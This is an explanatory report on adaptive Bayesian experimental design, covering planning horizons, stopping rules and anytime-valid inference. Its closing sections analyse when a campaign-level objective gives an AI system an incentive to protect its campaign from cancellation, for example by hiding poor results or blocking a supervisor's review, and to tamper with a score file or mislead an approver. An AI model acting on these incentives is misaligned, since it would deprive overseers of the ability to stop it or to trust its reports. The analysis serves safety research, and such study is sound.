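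The network gained more information in total than the exact one-step rule, although Foster and colleagues show the size of the difference only on a graph. The network only approximates the best possible plan, which would gain at least as much. Foster and colleagues say the exact one-step calculation takes an extreme amount of computation even for this small problem, so the same check would be impractical for 30 measurements of two sources on a plane.

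A less demanding way to isolate the effect of the horizon in a longer campaign is to train the same kind of network twice, once to maximise the total EIG and once to maximise only the immediate EIG. With the method that trains a value network alongside the policy, the second version only requires changing the reward that the value network learns. The two policies would share a simulator, a network structure and the same amount of training, so any difference in their performance would come mainly from the horizon.

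### A plume that the wind will move

Huan and Marzouk compared a planner with a one-step rule on a problem in which a vehicle on a line takes two measurements to find the source of a chemical leak. The vehicle starts at position 5.5, and the source is probably within a few units of 0. The air is calm for the first measurement, and then a wind carries the plume 10 units to the right before the second. The model includes the wind, so both methods could in principle prepare for it. Each measurement has a fixed penalty of 0.1. Each move can cover at most 3 units and has a penalty of 0.1 times the square of its distance.

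Under the one-step rule, the vehicle usually drives left towards the plume, takes a reading, and then has to follow the plume back to the right. Under the planner, it usually drives right at once and waits for the plume to arrive. For example, a vehicle that moves 2 units left and then 3 units right would incur a total movement penalty of 1.3 and finish at 6.5, well short of a plume centred near 10. One that moves 2 units right twice would incur a penalty of 0.8 and finish at 9.5.

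Over 1,000 simulated campaigns, the planner's average reward (information in nats minus costs) was 0.15, against 0.07 for the one-step rule, a difference of 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.03. The ratio of these averages is a misleading measure of the gain because it depends on the fixed cost, which neither method can avoid. Without that cost the averages would be 0.35 and 0.27, making the planner's reward 30% higher instead of about double. Huan and Marzouk chose the wind to highlight the advantage of planning, so the result is weak evidence of the size of a typical gain.

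### Gains from feedback

A policy with a longer horizon may beat a fixed design only because it reacts to results. A fixed design already involves planning ahead, since the experimenter chooses all its experiments together.

Hedman and colleagues simulated a search for one source on a plane using ten measurements. Random positions gained 3.6 nats, a fixed list of positions chosen together gained 3.9, and DAD gained 7.0. The fixed list and DAD were both optimized for the total EIG of the ten measurements, but only DAD could respond to the readings, so the difference of about 3.1 nats between them is mostly the value of feedback. Choosing the whole list together added only about 0.3 nats over random positions.

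Feedback also explains the result of Huan and Marzouk's second comparison. They gave the vehicle a precise sensor that it could use only if the first measurement reduced the variance of its beliefs from 4 to below 3. This time the planner drove left first, despite the larger penalty, to get a reading that might let it use the sensor. It qualified to use the sensor in about 55% of campaigns, compared with 8% for the best fixed design. Its average reward was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for the fixed design.

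The planner averaged 0.51 in the campaigns that unlocked the sensor and −0.01 in the rest, so its first move was risky. But Huan and Marzouk compared the planner only with a fixed design in this case, which doesn't show that planning was necessary. The one-step rule also drove left in the first version of the problem, for the immediate information, and it might have unlocked the sensor just as often.

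The same limit applies to *screening* experiments, which aim to find the few factors that matter among many candidates. A drug developer might have 12 settings that could affect how a tablet dissolves. If each can be high or low, there are 4,096 combinations. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026) train a policy network for this problem. Its training score counts only information about which factors have an effect, not how large each effect is.

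In simulations based on published experiments, the network matched or beat the strongest fixed Bayesian design. Its advantage was largest when there were few runs relative to the number of factors. If the developer already knew which factors mattered and how noisy the measurements were, the results would not affect the choice of the next run, as in the Gaussian problems described earlier. Feedback therefore helps mainly by narrowing down the list of factors, which is most useful when there are too few runs to test them all thoroughly. A one-step rule would also benefit from this feedback, so the gain over a fixed design doesn't measure the value of a longer horizon.

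### How well the planner is trained

The quality of a planner can matter more than its horizon. In a four-measurement version of the wind problem, Huan and Marzouk first fitted the continuation value using campaigns in which the vehicle nearly always moved about 2.5 units left. The resulting planner had an average reward of −1.20. A vehicle that never moved would have averaged at least −0.4, the fixed penalty for four measurements, because its expected information can't be negative. After they refitted the continuation value once using campaigns simulated with this planner, the average reward rose to 0.65 with the same four-measurement horizon.

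The delay-discounting results show a similar effect. Hedman and colleagues trained a new DAD network for the same 20 questions and reused the one-step result from 2021.

| Method | Total EIG, lower bound |
|---|---|
| One-step method (Badapted) | 4.454 nats |
| DAD, 2025 network | 4.778 nats |
| DAD, 2021 network | 5.021 nats |
| Step-DAD, retrained after question 10 | 6.711 nats |

The new network's advantage over the one-step method was 0.324 nats, down from 0.567. Retraining after question 10, with 1% as many training steps as the original training, then added 1.933 nats, about six times the 0.324-nat advantage. Retraining doesn't lengthen the horizon, since DAD also plans to the end of the campaign.

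Step-DAD also gained about 2.3 nats more than the one-step method, but this difference again has several causes. Step-DAD drew a fresh sample from the posterior at question 10 and planned the remaining ten questions. Comparing it with a one-step method that used the same posterior sample would show how much of the gain came from planning.

In the source search, a network trained for 10,000 steps and retrained for 2,500 did as well as or better than a fixed network trained for 50,000 steps, if the retraining came after the fourth measurement or a later one.

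Planning ahead can also do worse than choosing one step at a time. In another of Hedman and colleagues' tasks, a simulated person compares two baskets of goods by moving a slider, and the system has ten comparisons to learn the person's preferences. The one-step method gained 13.3 nats, while DAD's gain was bounded between 10.2 and 11.5. The one-step result had a large standard error of almost 1 nat, but even DAD's upper bound is nearly 2 nats lower.

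Hedman and colleagues attribute DAD's result to the ends of the slider, where many answers pile up and the likelihood jumps suddenly. Because of these jumps, training often settles on a mediocre policy. Step-DAD raised the total to at least 13.9 nats, the highest figure in their comparison, but its lead over the one-step method is about half the standard error of the difference. A fixed design revised once, after five comparisons, gained at least 13.0 nats, so on this task a single revision did about as well as one-step selection with feedback after every comparison.

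Lejeune Herman and colleagues encountered another training failure. When trained on information alone, their screening network could end up choosing nearly the same settings run after run, so they added a penalty to discourage this. A repeated run can add information when measurements are noisy, as the repeated disease test showed, so their claim that it adds none is too strong. But repeating one combination of settings only makes the result for that combination more precise, and can't show which of its factors produced the result.

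### How far ahead to look

How many experiments ahead a system needs to plan depends on how soon a preparatory step improves its results. This is easiest to see in *active search*, where the aim is to find as many members of a rare class as possible within a budget. A chemist might be searching for active compounds, for example. One-step selection tests the compound most likely to be active.

Suppose the chemist's library contains many unrelated compounds, each with a 30% chance of being active, and a large family of similar compounds. The family's members are either all active or all inactive, with a 10% chance of being active. One-step selection never tests the family, because 10% is less than 30%. A planner might test one member first, continue with the family if that member is active, and otherwise switch to the unrelated compounds.

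| Tests counted | Expected finds, unrelated compounds only | Expected finds, family first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.43 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 7.13 |

In a campaign of ten tests, a system that considers only the next three makes the same choices as one-step selection, and the expected number of active compounds found is 3.00. A horizon of four tests is long enough for the family to look worthwhile, so the system tests it first and the expected number rises by 14%, to 3.43. Extending the horizon further, up to all ten tests, requires more computation without raising this number.

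Putting the family first also helps more in longer campaigns, because an early success is worth more when more tests remain. It improves the total by 19% with 20 tests, and the improvement approaches 23% in very long campaigns if the family is large enough.

The benefit of looking ahead also depends on what the chemist needs. If one active compound is enough, finding an active family has no further value. One-step selection has a 97.2% chance of success in ten tests, while testing the family first has a 96.4% chance. No plan can improve on one-step selection in this case, although the library, the probabilities and the number of tests are unchanged. Planning ahead therefore helps a chemist who wants a long list of active compounds, but not one who needs only a single compound.

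### Measured gains side by side

The ranges below use both the lower and upper bounds on total EIG where a study reports them, but leave out sampling error. "±" gives the standard error of the difference.

| Task | Experiments | Baseline | Gain of the planner | Did only the horizon differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | One-step, approximate posterior | 1.86 to 3.61 nats | No |
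| Delay discounting, 2021 network | 20 | One-step, 100-point posterior | 0.49 to 0.67 nats | No |
| Delay discounting, 2025 network | 20 | Same | 0.24 to 0.35 nats | No |
| Delay discounting, Step-DAD | 20 | Same | 2.18 to 2.27 nats | No |
| Infection rate | 4 | One-step, approximate posterior | 0.04 ± 0.03 nats | No |
| Baskets of goods, DAD | 10 | One-step, approximate posterior | −3.16 to −1.86 nats | No |
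| Baskets of goods, Step-DAD | 10 | Same | 0.54 to 1.29 nats, ± 1.0 | No |
| One source on a line | 2 | Exact one-step rule | Positive, shown on a graph | Yes, apart from training error |
| Moving plume | 2 | One-step rule with the same model | 0.08 ± 0.03, net of costs | Yes, apart from fitting error |
| Plume with a precise sensor | 2 | Fixed design | 0.11 ± 0.03, net of costs | No, feedback differed |
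| Screening | Small budgets | Best fixed Bayesian design | Zero or positive | No, feedback differed |

Both comparisons that isolate the horizon have only two experiments, so the planner had just one later experiment to prepare for. A longer campaign offers more chances to prepare, but it also gives a one-step rule more chances to recover from a poor start. We therefore can't infer from these two results whether the gain would be larger or smaller over 20 or 30 experiments.

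### When the planner's model is also the truth

Most of these simulations use the same model to generate the planner's training campaigns, generate the test outcomes, and measure how much information those outcomes provide. Such simulations never test the planner under conditions that its model doesn't cover, although it might face them in a real laboratory.

This can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose the chemist is wrong about the family, and each member is independently active with probability 10%. A planner whose model still treats the family as all active or all inactive tests it first, and returns to the unrelated compounds as soon as a member fails. It now finds an average of 2.78 active compounds in ten tests, while one-step selection still finds 3.00 because it never relied on the family. A simulation that used the planner's own model would have shown a 14% gain, but the actual result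 is a 7% loss.

The moving-plume example has the same risk. The planner moves to the right because its model includes wind. If the wind never came, the planner would take its first reading farther from the plume than the one-step rule does, and would start its second move from a worse position.

Hedman and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by testing a wrong prior, but they kept the physical model of the signal and compared DAD only with its retrained version. A more demanding test would generate outcomes from a model that neither the planner nor the one-step rule uses, and compare the accuracy of their final answers. EIG would be a poor score for this test because the information gain calculated under a wrong model can be large even when the posterior concentrates on a wrong answer.

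Simulated campaigns also usually last exactly as long as planned. If the chemist's ten-test campaign ended after three tests, starting with the family would find an average of 0.84 active compounds, against 0.90 for one-step selection. Some planners are less sensitive to campaign length. Foster and colleagues ran their 30-measurement source network in campaigns of other lengths, and it still beat the other methods.

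Hedman and colleagues trained the delay-discounting network for 20 questions and then ran it for 40, and it did much worse beyond the first 20. In one set of tests, it gained at most about 1.0 nat from the last 24 questions, while a version retrained after questions 8 and 16 gained at least 4.2 nats. A policy trained for a fixed number of questions can therefore make poor use of extra questions, even when its model of each answer is exactly right.

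## Fixed budgets and systems that choose when to stop

People can settle how long a campaign lasts in three main ways. They can fix the number of experiments in advance, as in most of the simulations so far. They can assign a penalty to each experiment and let the system stop when more information isn't worth the penalty. Or they can do neither, which leaves the campaign open-ended. The *stopping rule* determines when the campaign ends.

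### Stopping at a price

Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate an unknown mean. Its prior for the mean is Gaussian with variance 1, and each measurement adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. After n measurements the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), whatever the readings were. The nth measurement therefore has an EIG of ½ ln((n + 1)/n) nats. The last column of the table subtracts a penalty of 0.1 nats per measurement.

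| Measurement | EIG | Total information | Total after paying the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.549 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.693 | 0.393 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.805 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.896 | 0.396 |

The system stops after four measurements because the fifth would yield 0.091 nats, less than the threshold of 0.1. To set this threshold, people have to decide what information is worth. If a measurement costs £500 and the laboratory would pay £5,000 for a nat, the threshold is 0.1 nats. The system takes nine measurements if the threshold is 0.05 nats and two if it is 0.2.

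A one-step rule that stops as soon as the best available EIG falls below the price gives the right answer here. Each measurement yields less information than the one before, so if the next isn't worth its price, no later one will be. The readings also don't affect the variance, so the laboratory could have worked out in advance that it should take four measurements. In this problem, a system that chooses when to stop does no better than a well-chosen fixed budget.

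### When a one-step rule stops too early

The one-step rule fails in the calibration example. If each experiment carries a penalty of 0.1 bits, the rule stops without running anything, because the best immediate EIG is the crude test's 0.029 bits. A planner calibrates and then reads the bit, gaining 1 bit of information for a total penalty of 0.2 bits. With a penalty of 0.02 bits, the one-step rule would run some crude tests but never calibrate.

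The one-step rule can also stop slightly too early when every experiment is informative. Take the disease test that is right 90% of the time, and deduct 0.25 bits for each run. After one positive result, a second run has an EIG of only 0.211 bits, so the one-step rule stops. But there is an 18% chance that the second run contradicts the first and returns the patient to even odds, where a third run would be worth 0.281 bits after the deduction. That chance adds 0.051 bits in expectation, more than the 0.039 bits the second run loses. The planner therefore continues until positives or negatives lead by two, which gives it a small advantage of about 0.014 bits per patient.

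### Wald's sequential test

The planner's rule for the disease test is an example of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for industrial quality control. Wald's test compares two hypotheses using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by the probability of the data under the other. Here each positive result multiplies the ratio by 9 and each negative result divides it by 9.

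People choose the error rates they will tolerate, α for declaring a healthy patient ill and β for declaring an ill patient healthy. Testing stops with a diagnosis of disease when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and with a diagnosis of health when it falls to β/(1 − α). With both rates at 5%, these boundaries are 19 and 1/19. One result isn't enough to cross either boundary, but a lead of two positive results gives a ratio of 81, and a lead of two negative results gives 1/81.

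The test takes 2.44 runs on average and is wrong 1.2% of the time. A test with a fixed number of runs would need five to do as well. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates can need fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A simple threshold can therefore solve a long-horizon problem exactly, as the Gittins index does for some bandits. Their proof covers one repeatable experiment with independent outcomes and two fully specified hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to a system that must also choose which experiment to run.

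### Learning designs and stopping together

Cheng and Huan treat choosing experiments and choosing when to stop as one problem. They prove that, for any fixed design policy, the best rule stops exactly when the terminal reward is at least the expected continuation value. The terminal reward is the information gained so far minus the cost of the experiments. The continuation value is the expected final reward from running one more experiment and then stopping at the best time.

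The proof works backwards, like the recursion for choosing designs, but the only options at each point are to stop or continue. This gives the best stopping rule for a given design policy. The best designs also depend on when the campaign will stop, so the system has to learn the design policy and the stopping rule together.

Their method uses an actor-critic pair of networks, like Shen and Huan's. It needs no third network for stopping, because the system compares the estimated continuation value with the terminal reward. Early in training, however, the designs are poor, so later experiments look worthless and the system stops. It then never simulates the later experiments that would have corrected the estimate.

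To avoid the trap, Cheng and Huan override most of the system's stopping decisions early in training, then gradually override fewer of them. By the last 30 rounds, the system follows its own stopping decisions more than 99.9% of the time.

The first test of the method used a version of the mean-estimation problem with a wider prior and a stronger signal. When 0.5 nats are deducted for each experiment, the exact solution is to stop after one, for a net 1.703 nats. When 0.25 nats are deducted, it is to stop after two, for a net 2.047 nats, although stopping after three would give 1.999. The trained policies came close to these optima, with or without the overrides.

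The overrides mattered more when a mobile sensor could take up to four measurements to find the source of a contaminant. Each move limits where the sensor can go next, so an early mistake is harder to correct. With a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, the system trained without overrides stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average, while the one trained with them stopped after slightly more than three and earned a substantially higher reward.

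In one simulated search with a penalty of 0.5 nats per measurement, the first system stopped after two measurements. It had gained 0.436 nats, a net loss of 0.564 after the penalty. The second system took three measurements from the same starting point and gained 3.698 nats, or 2.198 after the penalty. A single search is weak evidence about the average gain, and the second system's advantage depended on the size of the penalty. When the penalty was 0.8 per measurement, the two systems again stopped at different times, but their rewards were similar.

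Cheng and Huan also compared their policies with rules that stop when the reward passes a fixed threshold. In one nonlinear problem, the threshold rule took about two measurements when one was enough, and its reward was lower. Such a rule ignores the cost of the next experiment, so it is a weaker baseline than the one-step rule in the mean-estimation example. The comparison doesn't show how much planning improves on a one-step rule that accounts for that cost.

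### Without a price

EIG is never negative, so an objective that counts only information never favours stopping. In the mean-estimation example, a penalty of 0.01 nats per measurement leads to 49 measurements, and a penalty of 0.001 leads to 499. With no penalty, another measurement is always worth taking, even though a million measurements would yield only 6.9 nats in total. When Cheng and Huan set the penalty to zero, their trained policies ran the maximum number of experiments or close to it.

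If the unknown has finitely many possible values, noise-free tests may identify it exactly, after which stopping and continuing score the same under the objective. With noisy tests like the disease test, some doubt always remains, so one more run always has a positive EIG. Discounting later information makes this gain smaller but still positive.

An open-ended campaign therefore ends only when something outside the objective stops it, such as a person, a broken instrument or an exhausted budget. The next section examines whether the system would have reason to prevent people from stopping it, which depends on what actions it can take.

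### Whether stopping at will biases the conclusions

A system that chooses when to stop could stop when the data happen to favour a particular conclusion. This is a serious problem for the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the *null hypothesis* (usually that there is no effect) is true. When the null hypothesis is true, an experimenter who tests once at the 5% level gets a false positive 5% of the time, but this rises to about 14% if they test after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result. If they can keep adding batches without limit, they are certain to get a false positive eventually.

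In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites this survey and traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s.

Many Bayesians have argued that their methods are immune to optional stopping. Edwards and colleagues (1963) called it "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) separates three claims behind this view.

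The posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. Once we know the data, we know whether the rule would have stopped there, so the fact that it did stop adds no information about the hypotheses. The same data give the same posterior whether the experimenter planned ten measurements or stopped at ten because the results looked good. This assumes that the experimenter reports all the data and that the prior doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

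Another claim is that posterior probabilities remain *calibrated*, meaning that among campaigns that end with a 90% probability of disease, 90% of the patients are ill. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a system tests each one until positive results outnumber negative results by one, which brings the posterior to 90%. With no limit on the number of runs, every ill patient eventually reaches this point, and so does one healthy patient in nine, so exactly 90% of those who reach it are ill. Stopping at will therefore raises the false positive rate among healthy patients from 10% for a single run to 11.1%, but it does not bias the posterior.

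The remaining claim is that there is a limit to how far the error rate can rise. The *Bayes factor* is the factor by which data change the odds between two hypotheses. If the null hypothesis is true and fully specified, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In the disease example, the factor is 9 and the false positive rate is exactly 1/9. If the null hypothesis leaves a quantity unspecified, such as the size of the noise, the limit generally holds only on average over the prior for that quantity.

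All of this depends on the model being accurate. Suppose the disease test is right only 70% of the time, but the system assumes 90%. Then the system eventually assigns a 90% probability of disease to 43% of healthy patients, and only 70% of the patients who reach that probability are ill. If each patient were tested only once, 30% of healthy patients would get the same wrong verdict. The wrong model causes the overconfidence, but letting the system choose when to stop extends it to more patients.

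The prior can cause similar problems. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, simulated experiments that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The posterior odds were calibrated when the simulation drew the true effect from the prior. When the simulation instead fixed the true effect at one plausible value, calibration was slightly off with a fixed sample size and much worse with optional stopping.

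Researchers often use a standard prior for convenience, without believing it. For a type of corn that normally grows to 2 metres, one popular default prior gives a more than one in twenty chance that a new fertiliser adds at least 6 metres. Some default priors depend on the planned sample size, so the posterior depends on the stopping rule.

Statisticians still disagree about how much optional stopping matters. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that even undisclosed optional stopping is harmless as long as the experimenter reports a Bayes factor. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, concludes that this is true only under specific conditions on the prior and hypotheses. The second position is safer for a system that runs its own campaigns, because the system's designers will rarely know that the prior is right.

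### Evidence that remains valid at any stopping time

*Anytime-valid inference* controls error rates without fixing a stopping rule in advance. Its basic tool is the *e-value*, which Ramdas and colleagues explain as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything after each observation, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α (*Ville's inequality*). An experimenter who rejects the null hypothesis at 20 units therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check and whatever their reasons for stopping.

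For two fully specified hypotheses, the best bet is the likelihood ratio. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the resulting test is Wald's without the lower boundary. In the disease example, a healthy patient has a 1.2% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so for the other 98.8% of healthy patients the stopping rule is never triggered. Anytime validity makes it safe to stop at any moment, but the experimenter still needs a price, a budget or a lower boundary to decide when to stop in those cases.

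*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) applies this method to language-model agents. Its system, POPPER, designs statistical tests of a hypothesis, runs them on existing datasets, converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It stops when the product reaches 1/α or when it has run all the tests it is allowed. In one example about a gene's effect on an immune protein, the product was 0.5 after the first test, 2.67 after the second and 30.78 after the fourth, which passed the threshold of 10.

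POPPER had false positive rates of 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% on three benchmarks whose data columns had been shuffled to remove any real relationship. The target was 10%. A version that combined p-values by Fisher's traditional method had rates of 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed, so optional stopping may explain only part of the difference.

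The guarantee also requires each test to be relevant and correctly run, because a sound stopping rule can't correct for invalid p-values. Without a step that screened out irrelevant tests, POPPER's error rates on two of the benchmarks rose to 34% and 30%. With a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate on one of them was 78%.

### What each arrangement leaves to the system

| Arrangement | People set | The system chooses | Typical failure |
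|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The number of experiments | Designs | Too few experiments, or more than the question needs |
| Price per experiment | The price, and usually a maximum number | Designs and when to stop | A wrong price, or a poor estimate of the continuation value |
| Open-ended | Neither | Designs, with no reason to stop | Experiments that yield almost nothing |

A fixed number of experiments is the easiest limit to check, but it can waste experiments. If every patient gets five runs of the disease test, the first two runs agree for 82% of patients, who still get three more.

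Adding a penalty for each experiment avoids much of that waste by letting the system choose when to stop. However, the system bases this choice on its estimate of the gains from later experiments, so overestimating them can make the campaign too long. A maximum number of experiments limits the excess. Cheng and Huan's method sets a maximum whatever the penalty, and POPPER allowed at most three or five tests per hypothesis, depending on the benchmark.

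## What a campaign-level objective gives a system reason to control

A system whose objective includes information from later experiments would score higher if nothing stopped its campaign. But it has a reason to act on this only if its actions can affect whether the campaign continues.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem. Its nodes are the decision, the score and other relevant variables, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find *control incentives*. A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable.

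*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives an earlier version of this definition as a thought experiment. The thought experiment keeps the original decision but gives a variable X the value it would have had under a different decision, and lets the effects follow. If the score changes, the system could gain from controlling X, or lose from being unable to.

When the diagram contains a single decision, a control incentive over X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. Suppose a system chooses targets for a telescope. It gathers more information under a clear sky, so arrows lead from the clouds to the score. But no arrow leads from the choice of target to the clouds, so the system has no control incentive over the weather. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) defends this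 restriction on the ground that incentives should help predict behaviour, so they should cover only what a system can influence.

The arrows in the diagram have to represent real causal effects. *Agent Incentives* includes pairs of diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy, but only one diagram in each pair gives the right incentives. Records of past campaigns can be misleading. If campaigns with weekly reports lasted longer, the reports may have persuaded the funder to continue, or well-funded laboratories may write more reports. Only in the first case would a system have a control incentive over its reports.

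### Present and later states

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The paper's short-sighted training method, also called MONA, credits an action only with the reward for the present step, which can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later.

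Let sᵢ be the state that action i leads to and rᵢ the reward for that step, in a task with T steps. Their theorem compares the two systems at the moment of choosing action i:

- The short-sighted system has control incentives over sᵢ and rᵢ, but not over any later state or reward.
- The ordinary system has control incentives over every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T.

The proof traces the causal paths from the action to the score. The action affects the present state, each state affects the next, and each state also affects its own reward. Ordinary training counts all these rewards, so every state lies on a path from the action to the score. Short-sighted training leaves out the later rewards, so no path through a later state reaches the score.

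One-step selection corresponds to the short-sighted system, and campaign-level planning to the ordinary one. In a laboratory, the later states include the condition of the equipment, the remaining samples, the budget, access to instruments and permission to continue. A planner can have a control incentive over any of these that its choices affect.

One-step selection still gives a system an incentive to control things that affect its current score. Suppose the system computes its score from a file that says the disease test is right 90% of the time. Changing the entry to 100% would raise a run's apparent information gain from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. If an available action can change the file, the system has a reason to take it. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues point out that their short-sighted system still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval.

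### A step that protects the campaign

A chain of arrows shows where an incentive can arise, but not whether the system would gain by acting on it. Suppose each round of a campaign yields 0.5 bits of information, and the campaign has a 10% chance of ending after each round. The system can instead use a round to remove this chance immediately, but that round yields no information.

If a system never takes the step, the expected total over ten rounds is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 3.26 bits. If it takes the step first, the other nine rounds are certain and yield 4.5 bits, which is 38% more. The table shows how the comparison changes with the horizon.

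| Rounds counted | No step, 10% chance of ending | No step, 50% chance of ending | Step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.34 | 0.98 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

The step is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least six rounds. That minimum falls to three rounds if the chance of ending is 50% and rises to fifteen if it is 1%. A one-step system never takes the step, however long the campaign, because it always compares 0 bits from the step with 0.5 bits from the alternative.

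An objective that counts only information gives the step the same value whatever it consists of. If the 10% is the chance that a pump fails, the step might be maintenance, which the laboratory would welcome. If it is the chance that a supervisor reviews the campaign and cancels it, the step might be hiding a poor result or blocking the review.

The incentive to protect the campaign remains even when returns diminish, as they usually do in real experiments. In the earlier problem of estimating a mean from noisy measurements, with a 10% chance of ending after each round, protection is worthwhile at horizons of five rounds or more. This is because the protective step in effect replaces the campaign's last measurement, which is the least valuable one.

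A deduction for each experiment weakens the incentive much more. With 0.1 nats deducted per measurement, the system in that problem stops after four anyway, and the chance of an early end lowers its expected net gain only from 0.405 to 0.383 nats. If the protective step also carries a deduction of 0.1 nats, taking it would reduce the net gain to 0.305 nats, so the system has no reason to do so. The incentive is strongest when a campaign has no deductions and no limit on rounds. At 0.5 bits a round, an unprotected campaign would gain 5 bits on average, while a protected one would keep gaining 0.5 bits a round for as long as there was something left to learn.

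### Does a planner have such a step?

Planners already take steps that are useful only for what they make possible later, such as the calibration run that reveals nothing about the hidden bit. Such preparation also gives a system more to lose from cancellation, which can give it a reason to prevent it. If the laboratory in that example has three rounds, with a 10% chance of cancellation after each, calibrating and then reading the bit yields 0.9 bits on average. Using the spare round first to protect the campaign from cancellation raises this to 1 bit. If the laboratory had only the crude test, the same protection would lower the total from 0.076 to 0.057 bits, because it would take up a round of testing.

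Simulated planners can also learn to maintain the conditions for later experiments. For example, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's policy learned to keep feeding its bioreactor. This is an ordinary part of good experimental practice, and the policy couldn't affect a human decision about its campaign.

That limit is the main counterargument. The simulator that trains Foster and colleagues' network contains only an unknown quantity, designs and outcomes, and every simulated campaign runs to its full length. Nothing in it represents a supervisor or a budget that the network's outputs could affect, so the network can't take the protective step during training or learn its value. Farquhar and colleagues note more generally that training in a simulator gives a system no incentive to use real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

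We think the argument against is right for a policy of this kind, but it depends on how people built the system. Three conditions have to hold together before a campaign-level objective gives a system reason to protect or extend its campaign:

1. The objective counts later experiments, over a horizon long enough for the step to pay.
2. Some available action affects whether the campaign continues.
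3. The system's model represents that effect.

A sensor-placement network usually meets only the first condition. A one-step system that controls the laboratory's email might meet the second and third. Fixing the number of experiments removes the incentive to add more only if the system can't change that number, and it doesn't remove the incentive to keep the campaign from ending early.

The third condition is the hardest to rule out. The designer of a simulator knows which variables the simulator contains, but a language model may have learned from its training text that laboratories have budgets and that supervisors cancel projects. A system that learns from real campaigns may not even need an explicit model. If campaigns earned more reward after a certain kind of report, training can reinforce such reports even if the system can't explain why they help.

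### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose the Scientist AI, a system meant to help with science without acquiring goals of its own. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that estimates the probability of an answer to a question. The design aims for high intelligence but narrows the system's range of actions and tries to eliminate goal-directedness.

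The system would still help choose experiments. It would train a network to estimate information gain by repeatedly sampling a candidate experiment, a theory from the system's posterior, and an outcome of the experiment under that theory. A second network would then propose experiments, choosing those expected to be more informative more often. People would run or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. The system would also screen proposals for danger.

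This procedure scores each experiment by its own information gain, so it resembles one-step selection with some randomness and doesn't meet the first condition. It also has the weaknesses of one-step selection. A calibration run would score low unless the procedure's theories included the instrument's correct setting. Scoring the total gain of a campaign instead could fix this, but would bring back the long objective.

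Such a change would affect goal-directedness, which the paper defines as a preference for one outcome in the world over another. EIG doesn't favour any particular answer to a scientific question. Once the score counts later experiments and the model includes the possibility of cancellation, the system still favours no answer, but it scores a continuing campaign above a cancelled one, which is a preference about the world.

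The paper warns that a system designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. It suggests excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope and treating the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world. This would remove the third condition for the system's own code. But budgets and permissions are part of the world the experiments take place in, so someone would have to exclude them separately.

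The paper also says that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query could turn it into an agent. A campaign comes close to this, since each choice depends on the history. In the proposed cycle, people are involved between rounds and can refuse an experiment. A laboratory that automated this step to save time would lose that protection.

### Later versions from LawZero

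Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI. LawZero calls the danger "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. Its *Research* page describes a design in which a generator supplies ideas and a neutral estimator checks them.

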